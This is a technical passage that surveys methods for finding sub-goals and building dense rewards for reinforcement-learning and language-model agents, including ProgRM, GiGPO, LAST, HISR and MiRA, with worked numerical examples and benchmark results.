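In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the outliers were the key and the doors, and the ten cluster centres included ladders, platforms and the rope. These results depended on good exploration. In *Efficient Exploration through Intrinsic Motivation Learning for Unsupervised Subgoal Discovery*, Rafati and Noelle (2019) found that the same analysis of a random walk identified only two ladders and the rope. To explore further, they first trained the agent to reach places that an edge-detection program had picked out on the screen. The full system solved the room, which deep Q-learning had failed to do, but the edge detector contributed to that success.

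### Groups in a fixed order

Unlike k-means, *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery* uses the order in which the agent visits states. It learns groups of states that successful demonstrations visit in sequence. A person chooses the number of groups, and the states within a group can come in any order.

At first, the method simply cuts each demonstration into equal parts. Suppose there are three groups and two demonstrations: the successful DoorKey trajectory A, and a slower version in which the agent bumps into a wall for three steps before doing the same thing. Leaving out the goal, A has nine states and the slower version has twelve, so the first labels are:

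| State | Group in A | Group in slower version |
|---|---|---|
| L1, facing right | 1 | 1 |
| L1, facing down | 1 | 2 |
| L2, no key | 1 | 2 |
| L2, key held, facing down | 2 | 2 |
| L2, key held, facing locked door | 2 | 2 |
| L2, facing open door | 2 | 3 |
| D and both states on R2 | 3 | 3 |

Three states have different group labels in the two demonstrations. The method trains a neural network to predict the group from the state, and with these labels its predictions for those three states would be uncertain. With more demonstrations, it would tend to predict each state's most common label.

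The network classifies each state separately, so its predictions can return to an earlier group. An alignment step called dynamic time warping corrects this by finding the sequence of labels that best fits the predictions without going backwards. For example, suppose the network gives one state a 60% chance of being in group 2 and a 40% chance of being in group 1, but gives the next state a 90% chance of being in group 1. Putting both states in group 1 fits the predictions better than putting both in group 2, so the first state's label changes to group 1. The method then retrains the network on the corrected labels and repeats both steps until few labels change.

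The reward depends on the group number, Φ, which now counts from 0:

reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With γ at 0.99, moving from group 1 to group 2 gives a reward of 0.98, staying in group 2 gives −0.02, and falling back to group 1 gives −1.01. An agent therefore can't accumulate reward by crossing the same boundary back and forth. The reward is potential-based, so it leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

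During training, the agent also reaches states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the network's prediction may be badly wrong. A second network measures how unfamiliar each state is, and Φ becomes 0 if the state is too unfamiliar. An agent that moves from group 5 into such a state therefore loses 5 points, but it regains almost all of them if it returns to group 5 immediately.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks that give a reward only at the goal. In one, the agent tilts a board to move a ball through a maze of rings. In the other two, a four-legged robot walks to the centre of a circle or through a U-shaped maze. They used about 250 to 400 demonstrations per task, first to train the agent by imitation and then to find sub-goals.

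The agent learned all three tasks. The alternatives, including other ways of using the same demonstrations, made no progress on the ball game or the U-shaped maze, though one did about as well as the agent on the circle task. In the U-shaped maze, the demonstrations earned an average discounted reward of 0.0002, and the trained agent reached about 0.012.

The agent sometimes needed the check for unfamiliar states. When the ball-game demonstrations came from an expert that rarely strayed from its route, the agent solved the game with the check but got stuck in the outermost ring without it.

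In the ball game, four groups matched the maze's bottlenecks. In the walking tasks, the groups divided the route into roughly equal stretches but still helped, so sub-goals can be useful as markers of progress even if nothing special happens at those points. The number of groups made little difference in the two easier tasks, but in the U-shaped maze the agent learned much more slowly with five groups than with ten or more.

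The demonstrations came from a planner with access to the simulator or from agents trained on dense rewards, and a new task may have neither.

### Common steps in an app

*ProgRM* (2025) compares actions instead of states. For agents that operate a phone app, it finds the longest common subsequence of two trajectories, which is the longest list of actions that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

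Suppose two successful attempts at bookmarking an article go like this:

- open search, type title, open article, scroll, bookmark
- wait, open search, type title, open article, bookmark

The common subsequence has four actions: open search, type title, open article and bookmark. These form a "recipe" in which each action counts as a quarter of the task. If another agent opens search, types the title, scrolls, opens the article and gives up, its five steps get progress labels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75.

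Since a task can have several good solutions, *ProgRM* first groups similar successful trajectories and extracts a recipe from each group. It measures similarity by dividing the length of the common subsequence by the length of the shorter trajectory, and requires a similarity of at least 0.6 within a group. The two attempts above score 4/5 = 0.8. A language model then learns to predict the progress labels, and the agent's reward is the change in predicted progress at each step.

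The researchers tested this on 150 tasks in the WikiHow app, which has its own milestones for comparison:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.0% |
| Plus predicted success or failure | 58.7% |
| Plus progress from recipes | 59.3% |
| Plus progress from the app's milestones | 62.0% |

Recipes outperformed predicting success or failure by a single task out of 150. Training for longer with the app's milestones raised the result to 67.3%, but the researchers report no equally long run with recipes.

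Training on recipes made the model much better at judging success. The model trained only on outcomes mistook a failure for a success in 22% of attempts, compared with 7.3% for the model trained on recipes and 1.3% for the one trained on milestones. Some of the remaining mistakes were serious, such as a high score for an agent that gave an article a thumbs-down when the task was to give it a thumbs-up.

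### Comparing actions in the same state

Shared states are also useful when they aren't treated as sub-goals. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends GRPO, which compares whole rollouts from the same starting point. The extended algorithm, GiGPO, also finds states that occur more than once in those rollouts and compares the actions the agent took there.

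For example, two rollouts reach the same page of search results in an online shop. In one, the agent opens the second item, goes back, opens the first item and buys it, which is correct. In the other, it clicks "next page" and never finds the item. If the purchase earns 1 and γ is 0.9, the comparison looks like this:

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Advantage over the average |
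|---|---|---|
| Open first item | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Open second item | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.54 |

GRPO would give the first two actions the same credit. GiGPO ranks them correctly, although the wrong item still gets a positive score because the agent recovered from the mistake. GiGPO adds this step-level advantage to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole rollout.

This would help with the DoorKey trajectories. A and B are identical until the agent has passed through the door, where A turns the right way and B doesn't. Before that, both take the same action in each state, so A's positive step-level advantage cancels B's negative one. At the turn, the actions differ, so only A's action gets a boost. B's whole-rollout advantage still penalises it for picking up the key, but the step-level advantage singles out the wrong turn.

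Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The results are success rates averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Model size | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| WebShop | 1.5B | 51.5% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
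| WebShop | 7B | 68.7% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

The extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. Removing the step-level advantage clearly reduced performance, especially on the harder tasks, so this advantage probably explains much of the gain.

GiGPO redistributes credit but creates no new reward, so if every rollout fails and earns nothing, all the step-level advantages are zero too. It also requires a rule for deciding when two states are the same, which *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) calls a state identifier. In ALFWorld, exact matching worked well, with fewer than 35% of the step-level groups containing only one step. With noisy observations such as camera images, exact matches would be rare, and GiGPO would behave like GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching states with similar embeddings instead, but didn't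 test this.

### Habits and alternative routes

Most of these methods still need successful trajectories. *ProgRM* used one written by hand for each task its agents never completed.

A step shared by many successful trajectories may still be only a habit. The hand-written travel agent always dealt with the flight before the hotel, even when the user had already moved on to the hotel. In a sample conversation, one of the discovered sub-goals ended exactly at the switch from flight to hotel. The data could not show whether this order was necessary, because the agent never tried another. Comparing successes with failures doesn't help if competent agents have the habit and incompetent ones don't. An attempt that succeeds without the step would show that the step is unnecessary.

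Such attempts may become less common as training goes on. Late in training on ALFWorld, most of GiGPO's groups contained six to eight steps, which Feng and colleagues take to mean that all eight rollouts were behaving consistently. If so, successful rollouts would share many states just because they came from the same policy. Rollouts from early in training, or from several policies, would be better for finding sub-goals.

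Variety among successful trajectories creates the opposite problem for methods that look for states they all share. If half of the successful trajectories go through one door and half through another, neither door is a hub. In the simplified diverse-density calculation, with four successes and no failures, each door scores 0.008, while a single door that all four use scores 0.66. *ProgRM* can handle this by extracting separate recipes, but many tasks have steps that can come in any order, and the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of steps.

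*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) represents these orders as an automaton, a diagram of stages with arrows between them. Each stage is the set of sub-goals completed so far, and each arrow represents completing one more. If one person places blocks in the order red, yellow, green, blue and another in the order yellow, red, blue, green, both pass through the stage "red and yellow placed". The automaton therefore also allows red, yellow, blue, green, which nobody demonstrated.

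From nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, the method learned an automaton with six valid orders, which are all the orders that place each bottom block before the one on top. When the yellow block was missing, the robot used the automaton to switch to another order. Baert and colleagues used the automaton for planning, not rewards, but a robot could be rewarded for each new arrow it follows, whichever of the six orders it uses.

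Their method also avoids choosing the number of sub-goals in advance, by using a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions of states. Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations*, avoid this choice differently. Their agent can use either a detailed map or a coarse one that merges blocks of nine neighbouring states. Near a doorway, the merged states require different actions, so the coarse map becomes unreliable and the agent switches to the detailed one. The places where it often switches become sub-goals. In a two-room grid, the method identified the doorway by the 40th episode, but by the 50th it had also marked other states along the best path.

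Both methods still depend on some human choices. Baert and colleagues had to specify which features to cluster, such as the coordinates of each block. Their sub-goals are also regions around fixed points, so the method would treat the same stack at the other end of the table as a different sub-goal.

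## Segmenting and grouping trajectories with language

The description "yellow on red" fits a stack of blocks anywhere on the table, unlike the coordinates that Baert and colleagues clustered. Descriptions leave out differences that don't matter, so segments that look different can share one. Language-conditioned clustering therefore groups segments by words as well as by states and actions. It starts from recorded trajectories, whereas in some other methods a language model writes the sub-goals before any trajectory exists.

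### Merging captions

Suppose a robot has twice succeeded in serving a sliced apple, and a language model has captioned the segments of both recordings. One recording includes "take the apple". The other includes "pick up the fruit" and "pick up the knife". To compare the captions, a network turns each one into an embedding, and a common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

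To get a · b, multiply the matching numbers in the two embeddings and add up the results. |a| and |b| are the embeddings' lengths as vectors. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, and lower the more their directions differ. Here are some invented values:

| Captions | Similarity |
|---|---|
| "take the apple" and "pick up the fruit" | 0.82 |
| "pick up the fruit" and "pick up the knife" | 0.71 |
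| "take the apple" and "pick up the knife" | 0.64 |

A simple rule merges any two captions whose similarity is above a threshold, along with any captions already merged with either one. At a threshold of 0.9, nothing merges, and the two recordings seem to have no step in common. At 0.8, the apple and fruit captions merge, and fetching the apple becomes a shared sub-goal. At 0.7, the knife caption joins the group because it is similar enough to the fruit caption, although its similarity to the apple caption is only 0.64. A robot could then earn the reward for fetching the apple by picking up a knife.

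Changing the threshold can't fix some mistakes. "Put down the apple" and "take the apple" both describe handling the same object, and their similarity might be 0.86. Any threshold low enough to merge descriptions of the apple and the fruit would also merge these two opposites. They are easy to tell apart from the state, since the robot is holding the apple only after taking it, which is a good reason to use words and behaviour together.

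### Spreading a few labels over many demonstrations

People can write the descriptions, but labelling thousands of demonstrations takes a long time. Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021), in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, tried labelling only a tenth of them. They used ALFRED, a simulated household in which a robot with a camera pursues goals such as slicing a tomato. About 2,000 demonstrations came with an ordered list of instructions and 19,000 came with only the goal, but none were marked to show where one step ended and the next began.

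Their system, SL3, finds the boundaries with a network called the executor, which predicts the next action from the current instruction and what the robot sees. Take the first five steps of DoorKey's trajectory A, with the instructions "get the key" and "open the door". Suppose the executor gives the actions these probabilities:

| Step | Action | Under "get the key" | Under "open the door" |
|---|---|---|---|
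| 1 | turn right | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | forward | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | pick up | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 4 | turn left | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | toggle | 0.05 | 0.8 |

With a boundary after step 3, the probability of all five actions is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.096. A boundary after step 2 gives 0.006, and one after step 4 gives 0.019, so SL3 would choose step 3. For longer lists of instructions, it builds the best answer from the best answers to shorter problems:

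best(i, j) = max over k of [best(k, j − 1) + log p(actions k+1 to i | instruction j)]

Here best(i, j) is the log-probability of the best way to match the first i actions to the first j instructions, and k is the step where the previous segment ends.

A second network then generates instructions for the segments of the unlabelled demonstrations. SL3 retrains its networks on the new boundaries and labels, and repeats the process. In the first round, the executor can't yet distinguish between instructions, so a simpler model with three hidden modes provides the boundaries.

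Sharma and colleagues measured how often SL3's actions for a subtask exactly matched the demonstration. They matched 56% of the time with a tenth of the demonstrations labelled and 58% with all of them labelled. Supplying the true subtask boundaries raised this to 65%, which suggests that wrong boundaries did more harm than missing labels. SL3 never completed a whole task from the goal alone, largely because it navigated poorly. It completed 40.4% of tasks when a planner that knew the layout handled the navigation.

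### Skill codes from instructions and behaviour

In SL3, each skill has a written instruction. *LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) instead represents skills with a fixed number of learned codes. Each of its demonstrations had one instruction for the whole task, such as closing a drawer and then turning a tap, without marking where one part ended and the next began.

LISA's first network reads the instruction and the observations so far, and produces an embedding. LISA then swaps this embedding for the nearest entry in a list of K codes, a step known as vector quantisation. A second network, the policy, uses the code and recent observations to choose actions for the next H steps. The policy never sees the instruction, so the code has to carry whatever the policy needs from it. Training minimises

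imitation error + λ × (distance from the embedding to its nearest code)²

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Each code also moves towards the average of the embeddings assigned to it, much like a cluster centre in k-means.

Some codes acquired a clear meaning. When Garg and colleagues made a simulated robot use code 14 for a whole episode, it usually closed the drawer, whatever the starting position.

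Garg and colleagues also tried ordinary k-means on the instruction and state embeddings joined end to end. With 1,000 demonstrations from the BossLevel of BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the k-means clusters led to a success rate of 20.2%, compared with 49.1% for LISA. They point out that the two kinds of embedding come from different spaces, so distances between the joined vectors are not very meaningful. LISA could also adjust its codes to predict actions better, which k-means could not.

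The benefit of the codes depended on the amount of data. A similar network without codes scored 44.5% with 1,000 demonstrations and 72.0% with 100,000, the latter slightly above LISA's 69.8%.

LISA isn't much use for finding boundaries because it can change codes only every H steps. If H is 10 and the robot finishes closing the drawer at step 13, the code can't change until step 20.

### Merging a language model's segments

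A language model can suggest a boundary at any step. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduces LAST, which uses GPT-4 to cut ALFRED demonstrations into many small pieces, then trains a statistical model to merge them.

GPT-4 receives the goal and the list of actions, but no images. Its instructions are to divide the list into segments of up to five actions and describe each one. In one example, the robot takes 44 actions to microwave a slice of apple and put it on a table. GPT-4 produced 13 segments, with descriptions such as "navigate to kitchen step 1". It left out one action and put six in a single segment, both of which broke the prompt's rules.

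The statistical model can remove GPT-4's boundaries but can't add any, which makes the search far smaller. There are 2⁴³, or almost nine trillion, ways to cut 44 actions into segments, but only 2¹², or 4,096, ways to merge 13 segments with their neighbours. The model assigns each merged segment one of up to 100 skills, and training maximises

log-probability of the actions given the skills − mismatch − λ × description length

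The first term favours skills that predict well what the robot did. The mismatch is the difference between two sets of guesses about the boundaries and skills, one based on the whole trajectory and GPT-4's descriptions, and the other based only on what has happened so far. The two need to agree because a robot on a new task has no descriptions and can't see the future.

The last term favours trajectories with few changes of skill. With eight equally likely skills, recording each choice would take 3 bits, so 3 segments would need 9 bits and 13 segments would need 39.

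On ALFRED subtasks, LAST succeeded 52% of the time. A similar method without language scored 47%, and a version of LISA that turned GPT-4's segments directly into skills scored 46%.

Fu and colleagues then trained agents with reinforcement learning on six full-length tasks, letting them choose among skills instead of individual actions. On the three longest tasks, of about 200 steps each, only agents with LAST's skills ever succeeded. The agents received ALFRED's usual reward, so the skills helped by reducing the number of decisions rather than by making the reward denser.

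Without GPT-4's initial segments, the agent solved the shortest task every time but never solved the other five. Removing only the descriptions produced the best result of any version on one task and complete failure on another.

### Does the wording matter?

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) tested more directly how descriptions affect reward. They took two methods that reward agents for exploring and built a version of each that uses language.

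In the first method, AMIGo, a teacher network proposes locations, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching each one. The teacher receives more reward for goals that are difficult but achievable. In the language version, L-AMIGo, the teacher proposes a description, such as opening the red door, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a state with exactly that description.

The second method, NovelD, rewards an agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one:

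reward = max(N(current state) − α × N(previous state), 0)

N measures novelty, α weights the previous state's novelty, and the agent receives the reward only on its first visit to a state in each episode. L-NovelD adds a second reward of the same form, using the novelty of the description.

The researchers ran each method five times on 13 tasks from MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that includes DoorKey, and MiniHack, a set of fantasy adventure games. L-AMIGo scored 47% higher than AMIGo, and L-NovelD scored 85% higher than NovelD. These gaps generally widened in larger environments, where the number of states grew much faster than the number of descriptions.

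Most descriptions were irrelevant to the task. MiniGrid had 652 possible messages, and each task required only 6 to 12. An agent that earned a fixed reward for every message failed to learn, so it was important to favour messages that were new or difficult to achieve.

Mu and colleagues also replaced each message with an arbitrary number, which hid its meaning but still grouped the same states together. Both methods still did well. L-AMIGo scored 32% higher with real words than with numbers, while L-NovelD showed no significant difference. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the grouping. In MiniGrid, the grouping also gave the methods extra information, because the designers had already decided which events would get a message.

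### HISR: dividing the outcome among segments

*HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) creates a dense reward using segment boundaries that a language model chooses. It trains a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and a second simulated household, VirtualHome. The model first imitates expert demonstrations, then attempts each training task ten times. GPT-4o cuts these attempts into segments of one or more turns, where a turn is a thought and an action.

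A reward model then learns to score each segment. Nobody labels the segments, and the only requirement is that the scores in a trajectory add up to its outcome, R:

loss = (R − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ))²

In the two household environments, R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The loss constrains the sum of the segment rewards but not how the model divides it. By the end of the last segment, the model has processed the whole trajectory and can usually infer whether the task succeeded, so an easy solution is to assign that segment nearly all the reward. In ALFWorld, later segments did receive 66.3% of the reward.

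To move some of this credit to earlier segments, Lu and colleagues train a hindsight model. They remove one turn from a trajectory and train the model to fill it in, given the final outcome and everything before and after the gap. The importance of the missing turn is

z = exp[(1/β) × average of log(p_hindsight / p_policy)]

where the average covers all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the turn. The two probabilities are those that the hindsight model and the policy give to each token, and β is 0.3. If hindsight makes every token 10% more likely, z is about 1.37. If it makes every token 10% less likely, z is about 0.70.

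HISR adds up the importance of the turns in each segment, multiplies the sum by the segment's score, and divides by the total for the trajectory. Lu and colleagues give this example, in which the agent had to put a clean apple in the microwave:

| Segment | Turns | Score | Importance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the search | 1 | 0.030 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Get the apple | 2 | 0.092 | 0.291 | 0.168 |
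| Clean the apple | 2 | 0.045 | 0.240 | 0.068 |
| Open the microwave | 1 | 0.016 | 0.110 | 0.011 |
| Put the apple inside | 1 | 0.818 | 0.139 | 0.712 |

For getting the apple, the product is 0.092 × 0.291 = 0.0268. The five products add up to 0.160, so this segment receives about 17% of the reward, up from 9%.

Getting the apple has the highest importance here partly because it took two turns. If HISR averaged over the turns instead of adding them, the importance of getting the apple would fall to 0.146, and the first segment would rank highest. A segment can therefore have higher importance just because it is longer.

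A high z also doesn't necessarily mean that an action was important. If the next observation shows that drawer 3 is open, the hindsight model can easily predict that the agent opened it, even if the drawer was empty and irrelevant.

Dividing by the total makes sense after a success, when the rewards should add up to 1. After a failure, the scores should add up to about 0, so dividing by their total would inflate them unless the code handles failures separately.

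The final reward includes a bonus for valid actions:

reward = 0.7 × segment reward + 0.3 × (1 if the environment can execute the action, otherwise 0)

If the bonus applies to every turn, as the formula implies, an agent could collect a total bonus of up to 12 by taking valid but useless actions for all 40 turns of a household task, while the segment rewards for a success would add only 0.7. Lu and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and PPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier policy may have helped to prevent it.

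The strongest earlier method in their comparison, SPA, divides the outcome among individual turns. The results are percentages:

| Method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.1 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| PPO, outcome reward | 73.9 | 51.0 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 73.4 | 51.2 | 61.8 |
| SPA | 79.1 | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| HISR | 83.6 | 59.1 | 69.1 |
| HISR without hindsight | 80.6 | 55.1 | 63.7 |
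| HISR with turns instead of segments | 82.1 | 57.9 | 69.1 |
| HISR without either | 78.4 | 53.4 | 63.7 |
| HISR without the valid-action bonus | 82.8 | 57.5 | 68.6 |

HISR beat the alternatives in all three environments, but the segments contributed little. With segments instead of turns, the agent solved about two more of ALFWorld's 134 test tasks and about three more of VirtualHome's 247. The hindsight model added about four and ten, respectively. On WebShop, GPT-4o left 89.3% of the trajectories uncut, so Lu and colleagues used individual turns there, and none of the improvement came from segments.

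The ALFWorld results also differ widely between types of task. HISR completed 82.4% of the two-object tasks, compared with 58.8% for SPA, but only 65.2% of the heating tasks, compared with 87.0% for SPA. With so few tasks of each type and no reported spread between training runs, some of these differences could be due to chance.

### How much the prompt decides

Lu and colleagues attribute HISR's segments to GPT-4o's understanding of the task, but the segments also depend strongly on the prompt. For the two household environments, they tell GPT-4o to produce at least four segments whenever possible and to prefer more segments with fewer turns. A seven-turn trajectory with at least four segments averages at most 1.75 turns per segment. Even so, more than half of the segments in ALFWorld had two or more turns. Segments were longer in failed attempts, where GPT-4o often grouped several tries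 at the same sub-goal into one segment.

GPT-4o's segment boundaries weren't entirely consistent. In the apple example, walking to the sink belongs to the segment for getting the apple, but in a similar example with a bar of soap, it belongs to the segment for cleaning the soap. Lu and colleagues don't compare the boundaries with human ones or test whether GPT-4o would produce the same ones again.

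When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's segments with the four or five per trajectory that people had marked in ALFRED, LAST performed worse. They suggest that the human segments were too long to merge into reusable skills. This is weak evidence about which boundaries are more accurate, because LAST can merge segments but can't split them.

They also trained LAST three times with different random seeds, and five skills appeared every time, including navigating and taking an object from an open surface. This is encouraging, but the repeated runs don't test whether GPT-4 would produce the same segments twice.

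A related experiment suggests that a model's interpretation of a situation can depend on its role. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had one model plan and another act, and asked both to report the same facts about the same observation. Even when both were Anthropic's Opus 5, their reports conflicted in 26.5% of cases. The figure was 9.6% when the observations were text instead of screenshots. The two roles disagreed more than repeated samples from a single role did, so random variation wasn't the only cause. A segmenting model might be similarly sensitive to its prompt.

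It is also unclear how much good boundaries help. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, compared four ways of cutting expert trajectories. For each segment, they generated an alternative of the same length and trained a language model to prefer the expert's version. The scores are averages over ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of database tasks, from three training runs:

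| Where to cut | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-tasks chosen by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 |
| Where the model is unsure what to do next | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| After every three actions | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| Into three equal parts | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| No segments (best alternative) | 55.5 | 63.8 |

GPT-4o's boundaries gave the best results for both models, but for the larger one their lead over the next method was smaller than the variation between runs. Cutting trajectories without regard to meaning still beat the best method that didn't use segments. Gao and colleagues trained on preferences rather than a dense reward, which might be more sensitive to bad boundaries.

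Nesting segments would avoid the need to choose a single length. *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to group actions into subtasks, and those subtasks into larger ones. If an early subtask fails to produce a file and a later one creates it, the model marks the problem as solved. Liu and colleagues give the resulting summary to an agent before it retries the task. Success rates on a set of computer-terminal tasks rose by 7 to 22 percentage points, depending on the agent. The summaries serve as advice, but a reward could use the same structure to avoid penalising an agent for a mistake it later fixed.

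### Rewarding a group of descriptions

HISR doesn't group segments from different trajectories. GPT-4o explains each boundary, but the reward formula uses only the turn numbers, so HISR can't detect when two attempts completed the same sub-goal. L-AMIGo can, but only if the descriptions are identical. Mu and colleagues note that it would treat going to a door, approaching it and arriving at it as three separate goals.

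Merging captions by similarity could combine the two approaches. A method could caption the segments of successful trajectories, group the captions, and keep the groups that most successes share. It would then caption each new rollout and give a reward the first time a caption fell into one of those groups. None of these systems does all of this, and errors in the captions would become errors in the reward. Grouping could also cause errors. "Approach the door" and "arrive at the door" would probably have similar embeddings, so the method could reward an agent that approaches the door without reaching it.

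## Sub-goals written from the task description and checked in trajectories

A method that captions trajectories needs useful trajectories to start with. A language model can instead write the sub-goals from the instruction, before the agent has acted. Trajectories are then used to test the list and label progress. Yin and colleagues generate sub-goals for robots this way, and a program checks them against the simulator's state. This check is harder on a website, where the agent can't see the underlying state.

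### Four milestones for every web task

*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes MiRA, a Google DeepMind system that trains language models to carry out tasks on websites. The researchers first looked at how existing agents failed and found that in 42% to 49% of failures, the agent got stuck partway through and kept repeating the same actions.

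MiRA gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the task and a screenshot of the starting page, and tells it to write exactly four milestones. The prompt includes two examples for each type of website, in random order so that the model doesn't just copy a fixed pattern. One task is to ask for running shoes under $100 in r/sports, a discussion board on a simulated copy of Reddit. Its milestones are:

1. Go to r/sports.
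2. Start a new post.
3. Write a title and body asking for shoes under $100.
4. Submit the post.

After every step of a rollout, Gemini 2.5 Pro also judges which of the four milestones the agent has completed.

Each of these milestones leaves something visible on the page, but not all milestones do. When the task is to find an invoice's total, the last milestone is to identify the amount, which changes nothing on the website. The fixed number of milestones can also be awkward. When the task is to like all of a user's posts, the fourth milestone is to repeat the third for all the other posts, however many there are.

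### From milestones to a progress score

Four completions still leave most steps without a reward, so MiRA fills in the gaps. In a successful attempt, it assumes that progress rises evenly from one completion to the next:

progress at step t = [j + (t − t_j) / (t_{j+1} − t_j)] / K

Here K is the number of milestones, j is how many the agent has completed so far, and t_j is the step at which it completed the latest one. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to post its question about shoes and completes the milestones at steps 2, 3, 7 and 9. At step 5, it has completed two milestones and is halfway from step 3 to step 7, so its progress is (2 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625. The full set of labels is:

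| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1 |

The last stretch runs until the attempt ends at step 10, rather than stopping when the fourth sub-goal is completed at step 9, so that final actions such as checking the post also count as progress.

These labels treat every step between two milestones as equally useful. If the agent clicked the wrong link at step 5 and went back at step 6, its labeled progress would still rise at both steps. To limit this, Wang and colleagues discard attempts that repeat an action more than five times or last 15 steps or longer.

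They then train a network to predict the labels. Two existing agents attempted 1,237 tasks, and the network learned from the successful attempts. Its input is the task, the actions so far and the current page, and training minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the label. During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward is

outcome reward + α × (predicted progress after the action − predicted progress before it)

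where α sets the weight of the second part. With α at 0.3, raising the predicted progress from 0.50 to 0.60 earns 0.03. This looks like a potential-based reward but leaves out the discount factor, so it doesn't come with the same guarantee about the best policies.

*ProgRM* also trained a model to predict progress, but took its steps from successful trajectories instead of a written list. Both *ProgRM* and MiRA have to score states that successful attempts never reach. MiRA lacks the kind of check for unfamiliar states used in *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery*, so its predictions may be unreliable when an agent reaches one.

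### Do the milestones predict success?

Wang and colleagues tested the milestones on recorded attempts by a trained agent. They first used completion of all four milestones to predict that an attempt had succeeded. The precision was 0.79, meaning that 79% of the attempts that completed all four milestones were successes. The recall was 0.60, meaning that 60% of the successes had completed all four.

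The share of milestones completed distinguished successes from failures better, with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has completed a larger share of milestones than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

The results depended on which agent made the attempts:

| Agent | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
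|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger agents reaching the milestones more reliably. But in their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fewer web tasks than the trained Gemma agent. Another possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's way of doing a task is more likely to match the milestones because it wrote and checked them. The Gemma agent's figures may also be somewhat high, because MiRA had already trained it to complete milestones.

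The number of milestones mattered less:

| Milestones | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

A longer list is harder to complete by accident, which raises precision, but it also gives a successful agent more chances to skip something.

Some successful trajectories miss a milestone because the checker makes a mistake, and others because the agent takes a different route. When the task is to like all of a user's posts in one discussion board, the first milestone is to go to that board. In a sample run, the agent instead opens the list of submissions on the user's profile, scrolls down to a post and upvotes it. This is a sensible way to find the posts, but it skips the first milestone.

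### Results on web tasks

The main comparison is with WebRL, an earlier method that trains web agents on outcome rewards alone. With Gemma 3 12B, both methods started from the same model, which had already learned from demonstrations, and trained for six rounds. The tests were WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, and WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165. The results are success rates:

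| Test | Model | Demonstrations only | WebRL | MiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | Gemma 3 12B | 30.9% | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| WebArena | Gemma 3 12B | 18.8% | 24.0% | 30.4% |
| WebArena-Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 38.8% | 41.2% |

With Gemma, MiRA solves about 13 more tasks than WebRL on WebArena-Lite and 52 more on the full set. When Wang and colleagues removed the progress network, performance levelled off at about 35%, so the network probably accounts for most of the gain. The Llama comparison is weaker evidence because the lead is only 2.4 points, each result has a standard error of more than one point, and the WebRL model was a published one that had trained for longer.

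The gains were largest on GitLab, a site for managing code, and on a shop's administration pages, where MiRA led WebRL by 13 to 14 points. Tasks on these sites tend to have a strict order of steps. The two methods scored the same on map tasks.

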